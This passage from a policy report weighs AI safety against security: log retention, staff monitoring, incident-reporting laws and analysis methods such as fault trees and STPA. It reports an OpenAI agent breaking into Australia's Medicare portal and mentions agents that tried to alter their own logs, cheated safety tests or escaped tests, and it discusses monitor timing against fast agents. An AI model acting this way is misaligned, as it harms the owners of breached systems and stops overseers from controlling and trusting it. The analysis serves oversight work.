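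| Other Claude models, zero-retention contract | Nobody, except where the law or misuse requires it | Classifier results |
| OpenAI models, zero-retention contract | Nobody at OpenAI | The type and severity of an alert, and images flagged as possible child sexual abuse |

"Zero retention" in these terms means the developer keeps no readable copy. Under Anthropic's new system, the text still exists elsewhere for 30 days. Willing advises buyers to ask whether the promise also covers metadata, technical records and safety signals.

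Until the new system was ready, Anthropic gave eligible customers plain zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* states that effective detection requires stored data, so for almost three months the company served some customers without a check it considered necessary. This suggests that commercial pressure considerably influenced the timing.

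Individual users have less bargaining power than enterprise customers. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* notes that the June rule still applies to non-enterprise subscribers. At OpenAI, outside contractors rate some ChatGPT conversations to improve the model, according to Cnews.cz's *Vaši konverzaci s ChatGPT čtou stovky externích lidí*. Personal accounts are included unless the user opts out, while business accounts are excluded by default. Improving a product is a weaker reason to read someone's chats than catching an attacker, and a developer that wants users to accept safety logging should keep it separate from product improvement.

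Willing also writes that storage violated privacy rules, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), for customers such as banks and hospitals, but this is too sweeping a claim about the GDPR, which sets no fixed retention period. The regulation requires a company to have a legal basis for handling personal data, to handle only the data its purpose requires, and to keep that data only as long as the purpose lasts. A developer can probably defend keeping logs for 30 days to detect attacks, but would find it harder to defend keeping everything for years in case it proves useful.

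### Five ways to keep less

The simplest way to protect sensitive data in logs is to remove it before storage, using a filter that replaces names, account numbers and passwords in each conversation with labels. In April 2026, OpenAI released an open-weight model that does this, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026). But according to Cnews.cz, OpenAI concedes that the model can miss unusual identifiers. Even a filter that catches 99% of a million secrets leaves 10,000 in the logs. A detailed story can also identify someone without a name.

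Removing sensitive data from logs also destroys evidence. Hugging Face's responders, for example, needed to know which keys an intruder had touched. Replacing each secret with a keyed hash preserves some of this evidence, because the same secret always produces the same hash. An investigator can then see that one stolen key appeared in three accounts without learning the key. This protects long random keys even if the hashing key is stolen, but it doesn't protect phone numbers. Someone with the hashing key could hash all ten billion ten-digit numbers in under three hours at a million per second. European law therefore still treats such records as personal data when they are held by anyone who can reverse the hashes.

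Aggregate analysis replaces conversations with statistics. Anthropic described one such system, Clio, in December 2024. A language model summarises each conversation, and software groups similar summaries. A model then describes each group without private details, and Clio discards groups that are too small. Staff might read that hundreds of accounts are producing nearly identical advertisements, and Anthropic reported catching a spam network this way.

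Clio reports only groups of conversations above a minimum size, which hides individual attackers as well as private individuals such as patients. If a group needs 1,000 conversations, an attacker who makes 15 requests will never appear. Clio is therefore better suited to finding coordinated abuse than single attackers. The GDPR may not apply to the resulting statistics if they are truly anonymous, but it does apply to the conversations used to produce them.

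A developer can also keep only flagged items, which are a small share of all conversations. But none of the thief's requests would have been flagged on its own, so in that example this method would catch no more than zero retention does. The stored data is also unusually sensitive. Most flags are false alarms, so the store would hold innocent people's conversations about weapons or abuse under a label that suggests guilt. The GDPR restricts the handling of data about criminal offences, though lawyers could argue over whether an unproven flag counts as such data.

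Splitting the keys from the monitoring leaves the text intact but stops the developer's staff from reading it. Anthropic's new system works roughly as follows:

1. The prompt and the answer go to the customer's cloud storage, encrypted with the customer's key.
2. Software run by the cloud service scans the stored text from time to time for patterns across requests. Metz reports scans of 15 minutes.
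3. If the software finds something, the customer gets a report that contains neither prompts nor answers, and Anthropic gets an alert without access to the data.
4. The customer's own staff look up the conversations and decide what to do.

This works well when a key has been stolen, because the customer knows whether it hired a security tester and Anthropic does not, but it works badly when the customer is a criminal, because the report then goes to the attacker. OpenAI has the same difficulty. It can use its signals to decide whether to act against an account, but a flagged customer decides whether to share the text. For the most serious alerts, a developer could reasonably suspend any customer that refuses to show the relevant passages to an independent reviewer.

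Attackers who breach Anthropic will also not find the logs, because they are in the customer's cloud, where a stolen password may expose all of them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer now has to handle the alerts. A bank has staff for this, but a small company may not. Customer-held keys make it easier to comply with rules on who may see client records, but scanning those records still requires a legal basis.

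*OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026) reports that OpenAI is testing a stricter design that hides text even while the model processes it. This design brings back the problem of misuse inside an enclave.

Finally, a developer can record who reads the logs. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the conversations kept under the 30-day rule. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and Anthropic records each instance in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. This deters reviewers from reading conversations out of curiosity and helps to catch a bribed reviewer after the fact, if someone checks the log. The access log is sensitive because it shows which customers are under suspicion and contains personal data about the reviewers. But it barely hinders monitoring, so a developer that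 keeps readable text has no good reason to go without one.

### Monitoring employees

Logs of how employees use models help catch insiders. The court filing against Abdulrahman Alfozan, the former OpenAI engineer, describes what he looked for with an internal AI tool, information that presumably came from such logs. A monitor on coding agents also records the person giving the instructions, because it captures their prompts along with the agent's commands.

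Businesses that buy AI tools can monitor their staff in the same way. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes a service through which organisations can retrieve records of their members' activity. By default, the service keeps transcripts of sessions run on users' own machines, in apps such as Claude Code, for six years, unless the organisation sets a shorter period or has zero retention. That is far longer than the 30 days that Anthropic considers useful for detecting misuse. Few attacks would take six years to notice, so security alone hardly justifies the default, though companies may also need old records for audits or lawsuits.

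Logging damages safety when it makes employees stop asking certain questions. An engineer who wonders whether a test is dangerous might well ask the company's own model about it, or ask how whistleblower law works. If managers can search the logs, they can identify the engineer before he or she has reported anything. After OpenAI dismissed three researchers over how they handled information, its staff have reason to be careful about what they type.

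A company can reduce this risk without giving up the logs. It can limit searches to a small security team and to purposes listed in advance, and require approval from someone outside the employee's chain of command. It can also forbid searches meant to find out who raised a safety concern. European employers already face some limits. In 2017, the European Court of Human Rights ruled for a Romanian engineer whose employer had read his private messages, partly because the employer hadn't told him beforehand how extensive the monitoring was. American employers have much more freedom, so at most leading developers these protections will depend on the company's own rules.

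## Confidentiality in mandatory incident reports

Logs can show a developer that something has gone wrong, but other developers can learn from the incident only if somebody tells them. Several laws now require AI developers to report serious incidents to a government. Readers learn more from a detailed report, but it can reveal an unfixed flaw, a trade secret or personal data. A company that fears publicity may report late, say as little as possible, or avoid looking for incidents.

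The details in an incident report can help both the organisation fixing a flaw and an attacker trying to exploit it. On 10 September 2026, OpenAI e-mailed Services Australia, which runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare, to say that one of OpenAI's models had found a way to run commands on a Medicare server without a password. The agency needed this information to find the flaw. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agency took five days to confirm it. A criminal who had seen the e-mail in that time could have tried the same thing.

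### What the laws require

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three as following the same template. They cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The EU's AI Act imposes a similar reporting duty on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Its Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, sets the reporting deadlines.

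| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as an incident | Weight theft, tampering or loss of control that causes death or injury; catastrophic harm; dangerous deception of the developer | Same | Same | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | 2 to 15 days, depending on the type |
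| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | Same | Same | No separate deadline |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Public-records law | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | No blanket exemption, but confidentiality rules apply |
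| Permitted redactions | Secrets and security details, in published safety documents | Same | Same | In incident reports, what other EU law requires |
| Sharing | Legislature, governor, federal and state agencies | Other government bodies | Legislature, governor, federal and state agencies | EU and national authorities, in confidence |
| Aggregate report | Yearly from 2027 | Yearly from 2028 | Yearly from 2029 | None required |

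The state entries are based on the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026). The Illinois amendment dates from May, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Act on 6 July. The signed version has the same deadlines and recipients, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. Other details may have changed.

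When a reporting deadline starts matters as much as its length. In New York and Illinois, the 72-hour period starts once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. California's 15-day period starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a company could argue that it did not discover the incident until it finished investigating.

The state laws keep incident reports confidential but require little detail in them. A Californian report gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use of the model, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. The developer does not have to explain the cause. Under the EU Code, developers report the chain of events, their response and an analysis of the root cause. The law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that New York's new office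 may write rules that require more information after an incident. Since the states already promise confidentiality, they could reasonably ask for more detail.

Because incident reports are exempt from public-records laws, a journalist cannot force an agency to hand one over. California's legislators justified this by finding that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The states' redaction rules apply instead to the safety plans and model reports that developers must publish. A developer may remove trade secrets or security details from these documents, but must describe and justify each removal as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years.

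Sharing a report can weaken its protection from public disclosure. If California sends a report to a federal agency, federal records law governs that copy. Federal law has its own exception for trade secrets, but that exception may not protect everything California's exemption covers. California and Illinois tell officials to "strongly consider" such risks before sharing a report, whereas New York says only that they may consider them.

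### Stolen weights and loss of control

All three states list weight theft and loss of control as separate kinds of critical safety incident, with the same reporting deadline. But either one counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. If a foreign government stole a frontier model, the developer would have no duty to report the theft until the stolen copy killed or injured someone. That harm could come years later, and the developer might never learn of it.

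This is a serious gap because nobody can undo the theft, and a warning is most useful before the harm occurs. California's legislators could have used the broader definition in SB 53's whistleblower chapter, which also counts weight theft that causes property damage or loss.

The injury requirement has an exception for deception. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The OpenAI agents that tried to alter their own logs might meet the first part of this definition. The developer is the first to judge whether they also showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

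The EU Code puts theft by outsiders and a model copying itself out under one heading, serious cybersecurity breaches, which developers must report within five days. Grouping them makes sense because a developer who finds that weights have left its servers may not know at first who or what moved them. But the AI Act's definition of a serious incident requires harm, so it is unclear whether a theft counts if no harm has followed. The Code has no heading for other losses of control and classifies them by the harm they cause.

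### The Medicare breach under each law

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then broke into Medicare's statistics portal and retrieved non-public data there. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records.

OpenAI's security staff had documented the breach by 12 August, during a review of past training and evaluation runs. They e-mailed Services Australia 29 days later, at an address meant for tips from the public, and nobody there noticed the message for almost 36 hours. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office learned of the breach nine days after the e-mail, and he made it public on 24 September. Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian Senate inquiry on AI* (2026) describes it as one of at least four breaches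 of Australian government websites.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports him saying the company had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information". He also agreed that the breach might never have become known without the e-mail.

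If all four sets of rules had been in force and had covered the incident, the state laws would probably not have required a report. Nobody stole any weights or suffered an injury, the damage was far below a billion dollars, and there is no public evidence that the agent deceived OpenAI. The EU Code is more likely to have required one because it lists cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches, but even that is doubtful because the Act requires harm.

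| Rules | Report required? | Deadline if so, counting from 12 August |
|---|---|---|
| California | Probably not | 27 August |
| New York and Illinois | Probably not | 15 August |
| EU Code | Possibly, as a cyberattack | 17 August |

Under any of these deadlines, a regulator in California, New York, Illinois or Brussels would have received a report at least two weeks before OpenAI's e-mail. But none of these incident-reporting rules requires a developer to tell the victim, so Services Australia would have benefited only if officials had passed the warning on. SB 53's list of bodies that may receive a report does not include foreign governments.

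A shorter deadline also would not have helped during the 54 days before OpenAI documented the breach, because reporting duties begin when a company knows of an incident. A company that monitors its agents badly has less to report, so a reporting law works best alongside a duty to monitor.

Australia is now considering mandatory reporting, which OpenAI supports, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). If Australia copied the American definitions, its law would not cover the incident that prompted it. A better rule would cover any case in which a developer's agent breaks into someone else's computer, however small the damage, and would require the developer to tell the computer's owner.

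### Federal bills that could displace the states

All three states already let a developer follow a federal reporting rule instead of the state's own, once the state has accepted the federal rule as equivalent or stricter. California would accept a rule under which it receives no reports. New York would require a copy of each report at the same time as the federal government receives it. The Illinois amendment also requires the federal rule to include independent audits.

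Congress could go further and forbid state rules. The Great American AI Act, a June 2026 discussion draft, would require reports to federal and state regulators within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). If these deadlines replaced the state ones, developers in New York and Illinois would have five times as long to report most incidents. The draft's transparency and auditing requirements would lapse after three years unless Congress renewed them, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) explains. A Senate draft by Marsha Blackburn would override only state rules that conflict with it, according to Mondaq.

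A draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately was leaked in late 2026. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours writes that it would stop states from requiring incident reports and would undo most of the three state laws. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the parts that override state law. The changes Wiblin describes concern standards for evaluators and rules on kill switches, so it is unclear whether states could still require incident reports. Wiblin's main objection to the bill is that states would lose the power to halt dangerous training.

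Sending incident reports to a single federal office has some advantages for confidentiality. Each office that stores the reports is another target for spies, and one office could build up more expertise than four. But if that office ignores a report, nobody else will know to act. New York's system of copies guards against this, but it creates a second archive that spies could target. While the reports are as short as the state laws allow, the safeguard seems worth that risk.

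### What aviation and cyber reporting promise

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain near Washington after its crew descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. The crash helped bring about the US Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976.

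Pilots and air traffic controllers send their reports to NASA, which does not regulate them. NASA removes names and other identifying details, then publishes many of the reports in a searchable database. The aviation regulator has agreed not to use the reports to punish people, except in cases of accidents and crimes. A pilot who accidentally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can also usually avoid a penalty. These protections have to be generous because reporting is voluntary.

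US cyber law offers confidentiality in return for mandatory reports. Under a 2022 law, operators of critical infrastructure must report a major cyber incident to the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it occurred. The public cannot obtain the report under freedom-of-information law, and regulators generally may not base enforcement on it. CISA must check reports for threats that others need to know about and hide the victim's identity when it warns them. But the reporting duty depends on detailed rules, which CISA had not finished by the end of 2025.

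| | Aviation reports | US cyber reports | State AI laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must one report? | No | Yes, once the rules apply | Yes |
| Protection from punishment | Broad | Regulators may not generally use the report | None specific to the report |
| Warnings to others | Published without names | Sent out without the victim's name | No duty to warn other developers |

The aviation system's anonymity would be hard to copy for AI. A report about an unnamed crew that misread a chart could fit thousands of flights, but only a few companies build frontier models. A summary that mentioned an attack on a model-sharing site by hundreds of agents would identify OpenAI to anyone who reads the news. California's anonymised yearly report will face this problem. If three incidents occur in a year, officials may have to choose between revealing which company was involved and leaving out everything useful.

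The duty to warn others is easier to copy. California, New York and Illinois require officials to review incident reports, but not to tell other developers what to look for. An office could receive a clear account of a dangerous flaw and comply with the law without warning other developers, who might then repeat the mistake.

### The case for confidentiality

The argument runs as follows:

1. A useful report explains how the incident happened.
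2. Attackers can use that explanation until somebody repairs the flaw.
3. Developers who expect publicity will report less, or will look less hard for incidents.
4. A regulator can act on a report without publishing it.

So governments should keep the reports secret.

The Medicare e-mail shows that the risk of attack is real, but that risk mostly ends once the flaw is repaired, so it is a reason to delay publication. Permanent secrecy needs a lasting reason, such as a flaw that nobody can repair in copies of an open-weight model, or a description of an architecture that a rival could still use years later.

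Regulators depend on developers' goodwill even when incident reporting is mandatory, and a promise of confidentiality helps to preserve it. Fear of publicity should matter less when silence is illegal, but the penalties are small. California can fine a large developer at most $1 million per violation, which is under 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the fine covers. New York can fine up to $3 million for violations after the first. A developer can also often argue that an event did not qualify for reporting, and outsiders may never find out about it.

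The argument for confidentiality is weakest in assuming that regulators can act on reports that stay secret. Regulators have the power to read and share reports, but few have staff who could work out what a failure in one company's training system means for another's. If the reports aren't published, nobody outside government can tell whether regulators tried to work this out.

### The case for publication

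Supporters of publication can argue:

1. Developers build similar systems, so the same failure can occur at several of them.
2. Others can prevent a failure only if they know how it happened.
3. The people whom an incident affects need to know about it to protect themselves.
4. The public cannot judge developers or regulators on incidents that it never hears about.

So governments should publish the reports.

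There is evidence that different developers' AI systems fail in similar ways, since agents from both Anthropic and OpenAI have broken into other organisations' systems. This is a reason to tell other developers promptly, but most members of the public could do nothing with the technical details. Victims need a direct warning before any public announcement. Only the last premise requires publication, which can usually wait until the danger has passed.

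Publication could still discourage developers from reporting incidents. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 20 incidents a year. With permanent secrecy, developers report 18, and other developers learn from none. With immediate publication, they report 10, and everyone can learn from those 10. If the regulator publishes after a delay, perhaps they report 15. The regulator then sees three fewer incidents than under secrecy, while other developers can learn from five more than under immediate publication, though later. Nobody knows the real numbers, but a modest drop in reporting would not justify permanent secrecy.

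### Disclosure in stages

Much of the conflict disappears if different people receive different information at different times. The EU Code already works partly this way. Signatories send a first report within days, updates at least every four weeks while the incident remains unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. A fuller system could have four stages:

- Within 24 hours of a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, the developer tells the victim what its system touched. It uses a staffed security contact, and for a foreign government also the national cybersecurity agency.
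- Within 72 hours, it sends the regulator a provisional report. The developer must correct this later, whereas the state laws merely allow it to.
- As soon as the regulator understands the cause, it warns other developers who may have the same problem, leaving out names and anything that would help an attacker but not a defender.
- After 90 days, the regulator publishes a full account. The developer can ask for redactions, which it must justify, and the regulator can extend the delay while a dangerous flaw remains open.

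In the Medicare case, the victim would have heard about the breach by 13 August and the public by 10 November. The government released almost 100 pages of e-mails and messages on 23 November, after a senator asked for them. In them, officials worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready, a concern that a fixed timetable would have removed.

US securities rules offer a precedent for disclosing an incident's effects without all its technical details. Under a rule adopted in 2023, a listed company must disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. The company may leave out technical details if disclosing them would hinder its response, and the attorney general can delay the announcement if it would endanger national security or public safety.

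If delays are too easy to extend, a developer could postpone publication forever by citing a weakness with no repair date, such as an agent's tendency to keep trying when a task seems impossible. Each extension should therefore expire after a fixed time, and the regulator should publish how many reports it is still withholding and the date of the oldest one. If nobody knows how to repair a weakness, the regulator can at least publish what happened and withhold the instructions for reproducing it.

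Publishing trade secrets or personal data can still do harm after a flaw is fixed. Patients' details should never appear in the published version, and the regulator rarely needs them either. Information should be withheld as a trade secret only if publishing it would reveal the secret, and a company can usually explain that an agent escaped from a test without describing the model's architecture. If the architecture caused the incident, delaying publication won't satisfy both the company and the other developers who need the warning. The regulator would then have to decide whether that need outweighs the company's interest in keeping the design secret, and it could start by showing the full report to independent experts who don't work for a rival.

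## Methods for finding and settling trade-offs

A regulator who delays publishing an incident report and a developer who decides who may read its logs are both settling a conflict between safety and security. To settle it well, they must first identify exactly where the two goals conflict. Engineers in other industries have methods for this, but most were built for either safety or security and later extended to the other, and they handle some relations between the two goals better than others.

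### Fault trees, attack trees and the missing NOT

A fault tree is a diagram that starts from an unwanted event and works down to its possible causes. At each branch, an AND gate means that all the causes below it must occur, and an OR gate means that one is enough. An attack tree has the same form, with an attacker's goal at the top and the steps to reach it at the bottom. An engineer can join the two by taking a cause from the fault tree, such as a door lock that fails, and attaching an attack tree that shows how someone could make the lock fail.

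Joined trees are good at showing how an attack can lead to an accident. Seven of the fourteen methods that Kolb and colleagues surveyed combine fault trees and attack trees in some way. But ordinary trees are bad at showing a conflict. If a tree has only AND and OR gates, adding another event at the bottom can bring the unwanted event closer but can never prevent it. In a conflict, the same event causes one harm and prevents another. For a locked door:

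trapped in a fire = fire AND locked

burglary = burglar AND NOT locked

The second line needs a NOT gate, which ordinary fault trees and attack trees lack. Without one, the engineer has to draw "locked" and "unlocked" as separate, unrelated events, so the tree allows a door to be both at once. Some methods prevent this with special settings that rule out one event when the other occurs, but Kolb and colleagues point out that the conflict may then be hard to see.

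Writing out the logic also shows when the conflict matters. The door should be open if there is a fire and no burglar, and locked if there is a burglar and no fire, but no setting is right when both come at once. Kolb and colleagues found the same problem when they described the door in Event-B, a formal language for proving that a design obeys its rules. The rules were consistent only if fire and burglary never coincided, which they considered unrealistic. This suggests a partial solution, a lock that opens when the fire alarm sounds. The alarm would then need protection too, because a burglar could set it off.

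### A bowtie for agent logs

A bowtie diagram joins two trees at a central unwanted event, with causes on the left and consequences on the right. Barriers on either side can stop one event from leading to the next. Arnaboldi and Aspinall, who used a bowtie to reconstruct Facebook's 2021 outage, put accidental faults and deliberate attacks in the same left-hand tree. They found that conflicts appear almost exclusively on the right, among the responses, as with Facebook's choice between keeping remote login and disabling it.

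The same method can be applied to a proposal to let a developer's safety team read all the logs of its AI agents.

| Part of the bowtie | In this example |
|---|---|
| Causes | The agent has learned to keep trying when a task is impossible, or an attacker has planted instructions in a file it reads |
| Barriers before the event | Limits on what the agent can reach, a filter for planted instructions |
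| Central event | The agent does something that nobody authorised |
| Response | The safety team can read all agent logs, or it cannot |
| Outcome with access | The team can trace what the agent did, but a thief who takes over a team member's account can read every log |
| Outcome without access | The thief learns nothing from that account, but the agent may carry on unnoticed |

Giving the team access would help to prevent these harms:

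- An agent misbehaves in a way that no automatic monitor looks for.
- Agents in several projects misbehave in the same way, but each project's staff see too little of it to recognise a pattern.
- An agent cheats in a safety test, and the developer trusts the score.

It would also permit others:

- A thief with a team member's account collects the passwords and keys that agents have handled.
- A dishonest team member copies research plans or customers' data.
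- Employees stop asking the company's agents about their safety worries, because colleagues could read the questions.

In the notation used for the door:

missed misbehaviour = misbehaving agent AND NOT access

exposed secrets = stolen account AND access

"Access" appears in both lines, once with a NOT, so the conflict has the same form as the locked door. But access to a log can mean two things. Software can search it, or a person can read it. If the team can search all the logs but read only some of them, the lines become:

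missed misbehaviour = misbehaving agent AND NOT search

exposed secrets = stolen account AND reading

No term now appears in both lines. Five changes would make this separation work in practice:

1. Software replaces passwords and keys with codes before it stores the logs.
2. The team's monitors run over every log on a secure machine, and nobody can copy the text from it.
3. Team members can open flagged logs and a random sample, up to a fixed number per month.
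4. For an investigation, a second person can approve wider access, which ends when the investigation does.
5. The logs hide employees' names unless an investigation needs them.

To put invented numbers on this, let the developer store a million logs a month, and let the team open 2,000 flagged logs and 1,000 random ones. A thief with a team member's account could then read at most 3,000 logs in a month, or 0.3% of them. The random sample is there to catch what the monitors miss. If one log in 1,000 contains misbehaviour that no monitor recognises, then

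chance that the sample includes at least one such log = 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = about 63%

Some conflict remains, but much less than in the original choice between reading every log and reading none. If the misbehaviour appears in only one log in 100,000, the chance of finding it falls to about 1%, and the team would have to read far more logs. Someone who can run any search could also piece together a secret by searching repeatedly.

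### System-theoretic analysis

Trees and bowties start from something that goes wrong. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from who controls what, because an accident can happen even when every part works as designed. The analyst proceeds in five steps:

1. List the losses that nobody should accept.
2. List the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to those losses.
3. Draw the control structure: who gives commands to whom, and what feedback comes back.
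4. Work out how each command could be unsafe.
5. Trace how each unsafe command could come about.

An extension called STPA-Sec adds attackers, who may forge a command or its feedback. In the fourth step, the analyst considers what happens if someone gives a command and what happens if nobody does, so a conflict can emerge without a NOT gate. For the command "give the safety team access to the logs", the results might be:

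| How the command could be unsafe | What could follow |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when the team needs it | Misbehaviour goes unnoticed |
| Someone gives it to people who don't need it | Thieves have more useful accounts to steal |
| It comes too late | The agent has finished before anyone looks |
| It lasts too long | Accounts stay open after the investigation ends |

The first two rows show the conflict, because giving the command and withholding it are both dangerous. The last two show that timing matters, which is easy to overlook in a bowtie diagram.

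Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA and two related methods to an imaginary frontier developer that uses AI agents to write code. They based its controls on public documents. The six losses they considered include the loss of proprietary information, which is mainly a security matter, and the loss of human control over the company's own code and infrastructure, which is mainly a safety matter. One of their eight hazards, safeguards that don't match what the model can do, could lead to both. They also noted that a sound control can fail because it is slow. For example, a monitor that reports within 30 minutes may be too late for an agent that acts much faster.

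Their study is one of few published applications of such methods to frontier AI, and they call it exploratory. They had no operational data from a real developer, and they acknowledge that other analysts might have drawn a different control structure and found different hazards. In a survey of work up to 2020, Kolb and colleagues found no large case study of joint safety and security analysis in any industry. The methods are therefore better at finding conflicts than at proving that none remain.

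### Separate analyses that meet at fixed points

Johnson, Gheraibia and Kelly (2020), in *Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF)*, prefer separate safety and security analyses to having one team do both, because the two professions work differently. Safety engineers avoid risk where lives are at stake, while security specialists more often weigh a risk against the benefit of taking it. The argument that a system is safe also usually holds until somebody makes a major change, whereas the discovery of a new flaw can suddenly invalidate the argument that it is secure.

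In one framework, the safety and security teams use their own methods but exchange particular information at synchronisation points fixed in advance. They first agree on a shared vocabulary. After their separate analyses, they link the results by recording which security failures could break which safety requirements. When something changes, they follow the links to see what else it affects.

Johnson and colleagues linked 27 safety requirements and 21 security requirements from two widely used standards in a Bayesian network, a model that calculates how likely some events are given others. A security specialist enters which kind of security requirement has failed, and the network estimates the chance that safety requirements about timing, failure handling or communication have failed too. The safety engineer can then respond without understanding the security flaw. But the links depend on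 the researchers' judgement, and the trial did not involve a real industrial project.

An AI developer could set synchronisation points before a training run, before staff start using a model, before its release, and after every incident. For example, after a break-in, the security team might close an outgoing connection without knowing that a safety monitor sends its alerts through it. If the safety and security teams had linked their requirements, they would learn this the same day rather than when an alert failed to arrive.

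Fixed meetings are worthwhile because collaboration does not seem to happen by itself. Gleirscher and Nyokabi (2018), in *Safety Practice and its Practitioners*, surveyed people who work on the safety of systems such as aircraft, cars and railways. The 95 who answered the questions about security mostly saw the interaction between safety and security as critical, and agreed that a lack of collaboration harms safety work. They also agreed that safety and security specialists rarely interact when setting requirements or checking that a system meets them. They accepted that safety depends on security but had no clear consensus on whether security depends on safety.

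Only four people in the whole survey, which had 124 full or partial responses, reported knowing methods for assessing security threats. Most respondents would therefore have needed a security specialist's help with a joint analysis. The survey dates from 2017, relied on volunteers and did not concern AI, so it cannot show how well teams at AI developers work together now. But the lack of contact over requirements would be a problem anywhere, because a redesign takes the least work at that stage.

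### Five ways to settle a conflict

Once a team has found a conflict, it has five main ways to settle it, and each works only under certain conditions:

- Redesign the measure so that both goals are met. This works if the goals need different things from it. The safety team needed to find misbehaviour and the security team needed to hide passwords, so searching without reading helped both. It fails if both sides need the same thing, as when an attacker and a defender ask a model the same question.
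- Limit who sees what. This works if the people who are let in can recognise a danger and are free to report it. It fails if they depend on the manager whose project they review.
- Limit for how long. A temporary secret works if the danger passes, as it does when a company repairs a flaw. Temporary access works if a visitor can't take much away in the time. It is a weak protection for an idea such as a new architecture.
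- Stage the release. This works if the first group is likely to find the problem, and if somebody has the power to stop the next stage.
- Rank the goals by how severe and how reversible the possible harms are. This works if people can compare the harms and somebody has the authority to choose. The designers of cockpit doors had to do this.

It makes sense to try these methods in roughly this order, because a successful redesign sacrifices neither goal, while ranking the goals means accepting some harm to one of them. A manager in a hurry may rank the goals immediately and miss an easy redesign. Several methods can also be combined, and the changes to the log system use the first three.

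### Ranking harms without a common scale

Reversibility is often the easier half of the ranking to judge. If a thief copies passwords from the logs, the developer can replace them the same day, but it cannot undo the theft of a new architecture. So the safety team might get quick access to logs that contain passwords, and slower, supervised access to logs that describe the next model. When only one of two possible mistakes can be undone, a developer that is unsure should usually risk that one.

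Comparing severity is harder, but the car industry's cybersecurity standard, ISO 21434, offers a partial method. *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (Dantas, Nigam and Ruess, 2020) explains that engineers rate the impact of each damage scenario on safety, finances, operation and privacy as negligible, moderate, major or severe. In the paper's example, headlights that suddenly go out at night have a major impact on safety and operation, and a negligible impact on finances and privacy.

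An AI developer could rate its risks in the same way. A leak of customers' conversations might be severe for privacy and moderate for safety, while an unnoticed rogue agent might be major for safety and negligible for privacy. The ratings make disagreements easier to discuss, but someone still has to decide how to weigh privacy against safety.

Probabilities are no easier to combine. If a component can fail in two independent ways, with chances of 10% and 20%, a fault tree gives a combined chance of 28%. An attack tree with the same figures usually gives 20%, because it assumes the attacker will choose the way more likely to succeed. Both methods are reasonable, but an engineer who joins the trees has to choose between them. Johnson and colleagues think no single standard can measure both safety and security risks. Carlucci and colleagues note that there is no historical rate of catastrophe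 from which to estimate the risk of losing control over AI, and that tests of how a model is inclined to behave are too immature to use instead.

A rough calculation can still help. Assume that without access to the logs there is a 5% chance each year that a rogue agent does serious harm that the safety team would have prevented. With access, there is a 1% chance each year that a thief uses a team member's account to steal secrets. Then access is the better choice unless

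harm from the theft / harm from the rogue agent > 5% / 1% = 5

If the security team can only put the chance of theft between 0.3% and 3%, the break-even point lies between about 1.7 and 17. Anyone who thinks the two harms are about equally bad should grant access, and anyone who thinks the theft would be 50 times worse should refuse it. For judgments between 1.7 and 17, the decision depends on a guess about the chance of theft. The developer would then do better to reduce the conflict, for example by limiting what each account can open, than to argue about the guess.

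### What developers' frameworks settle

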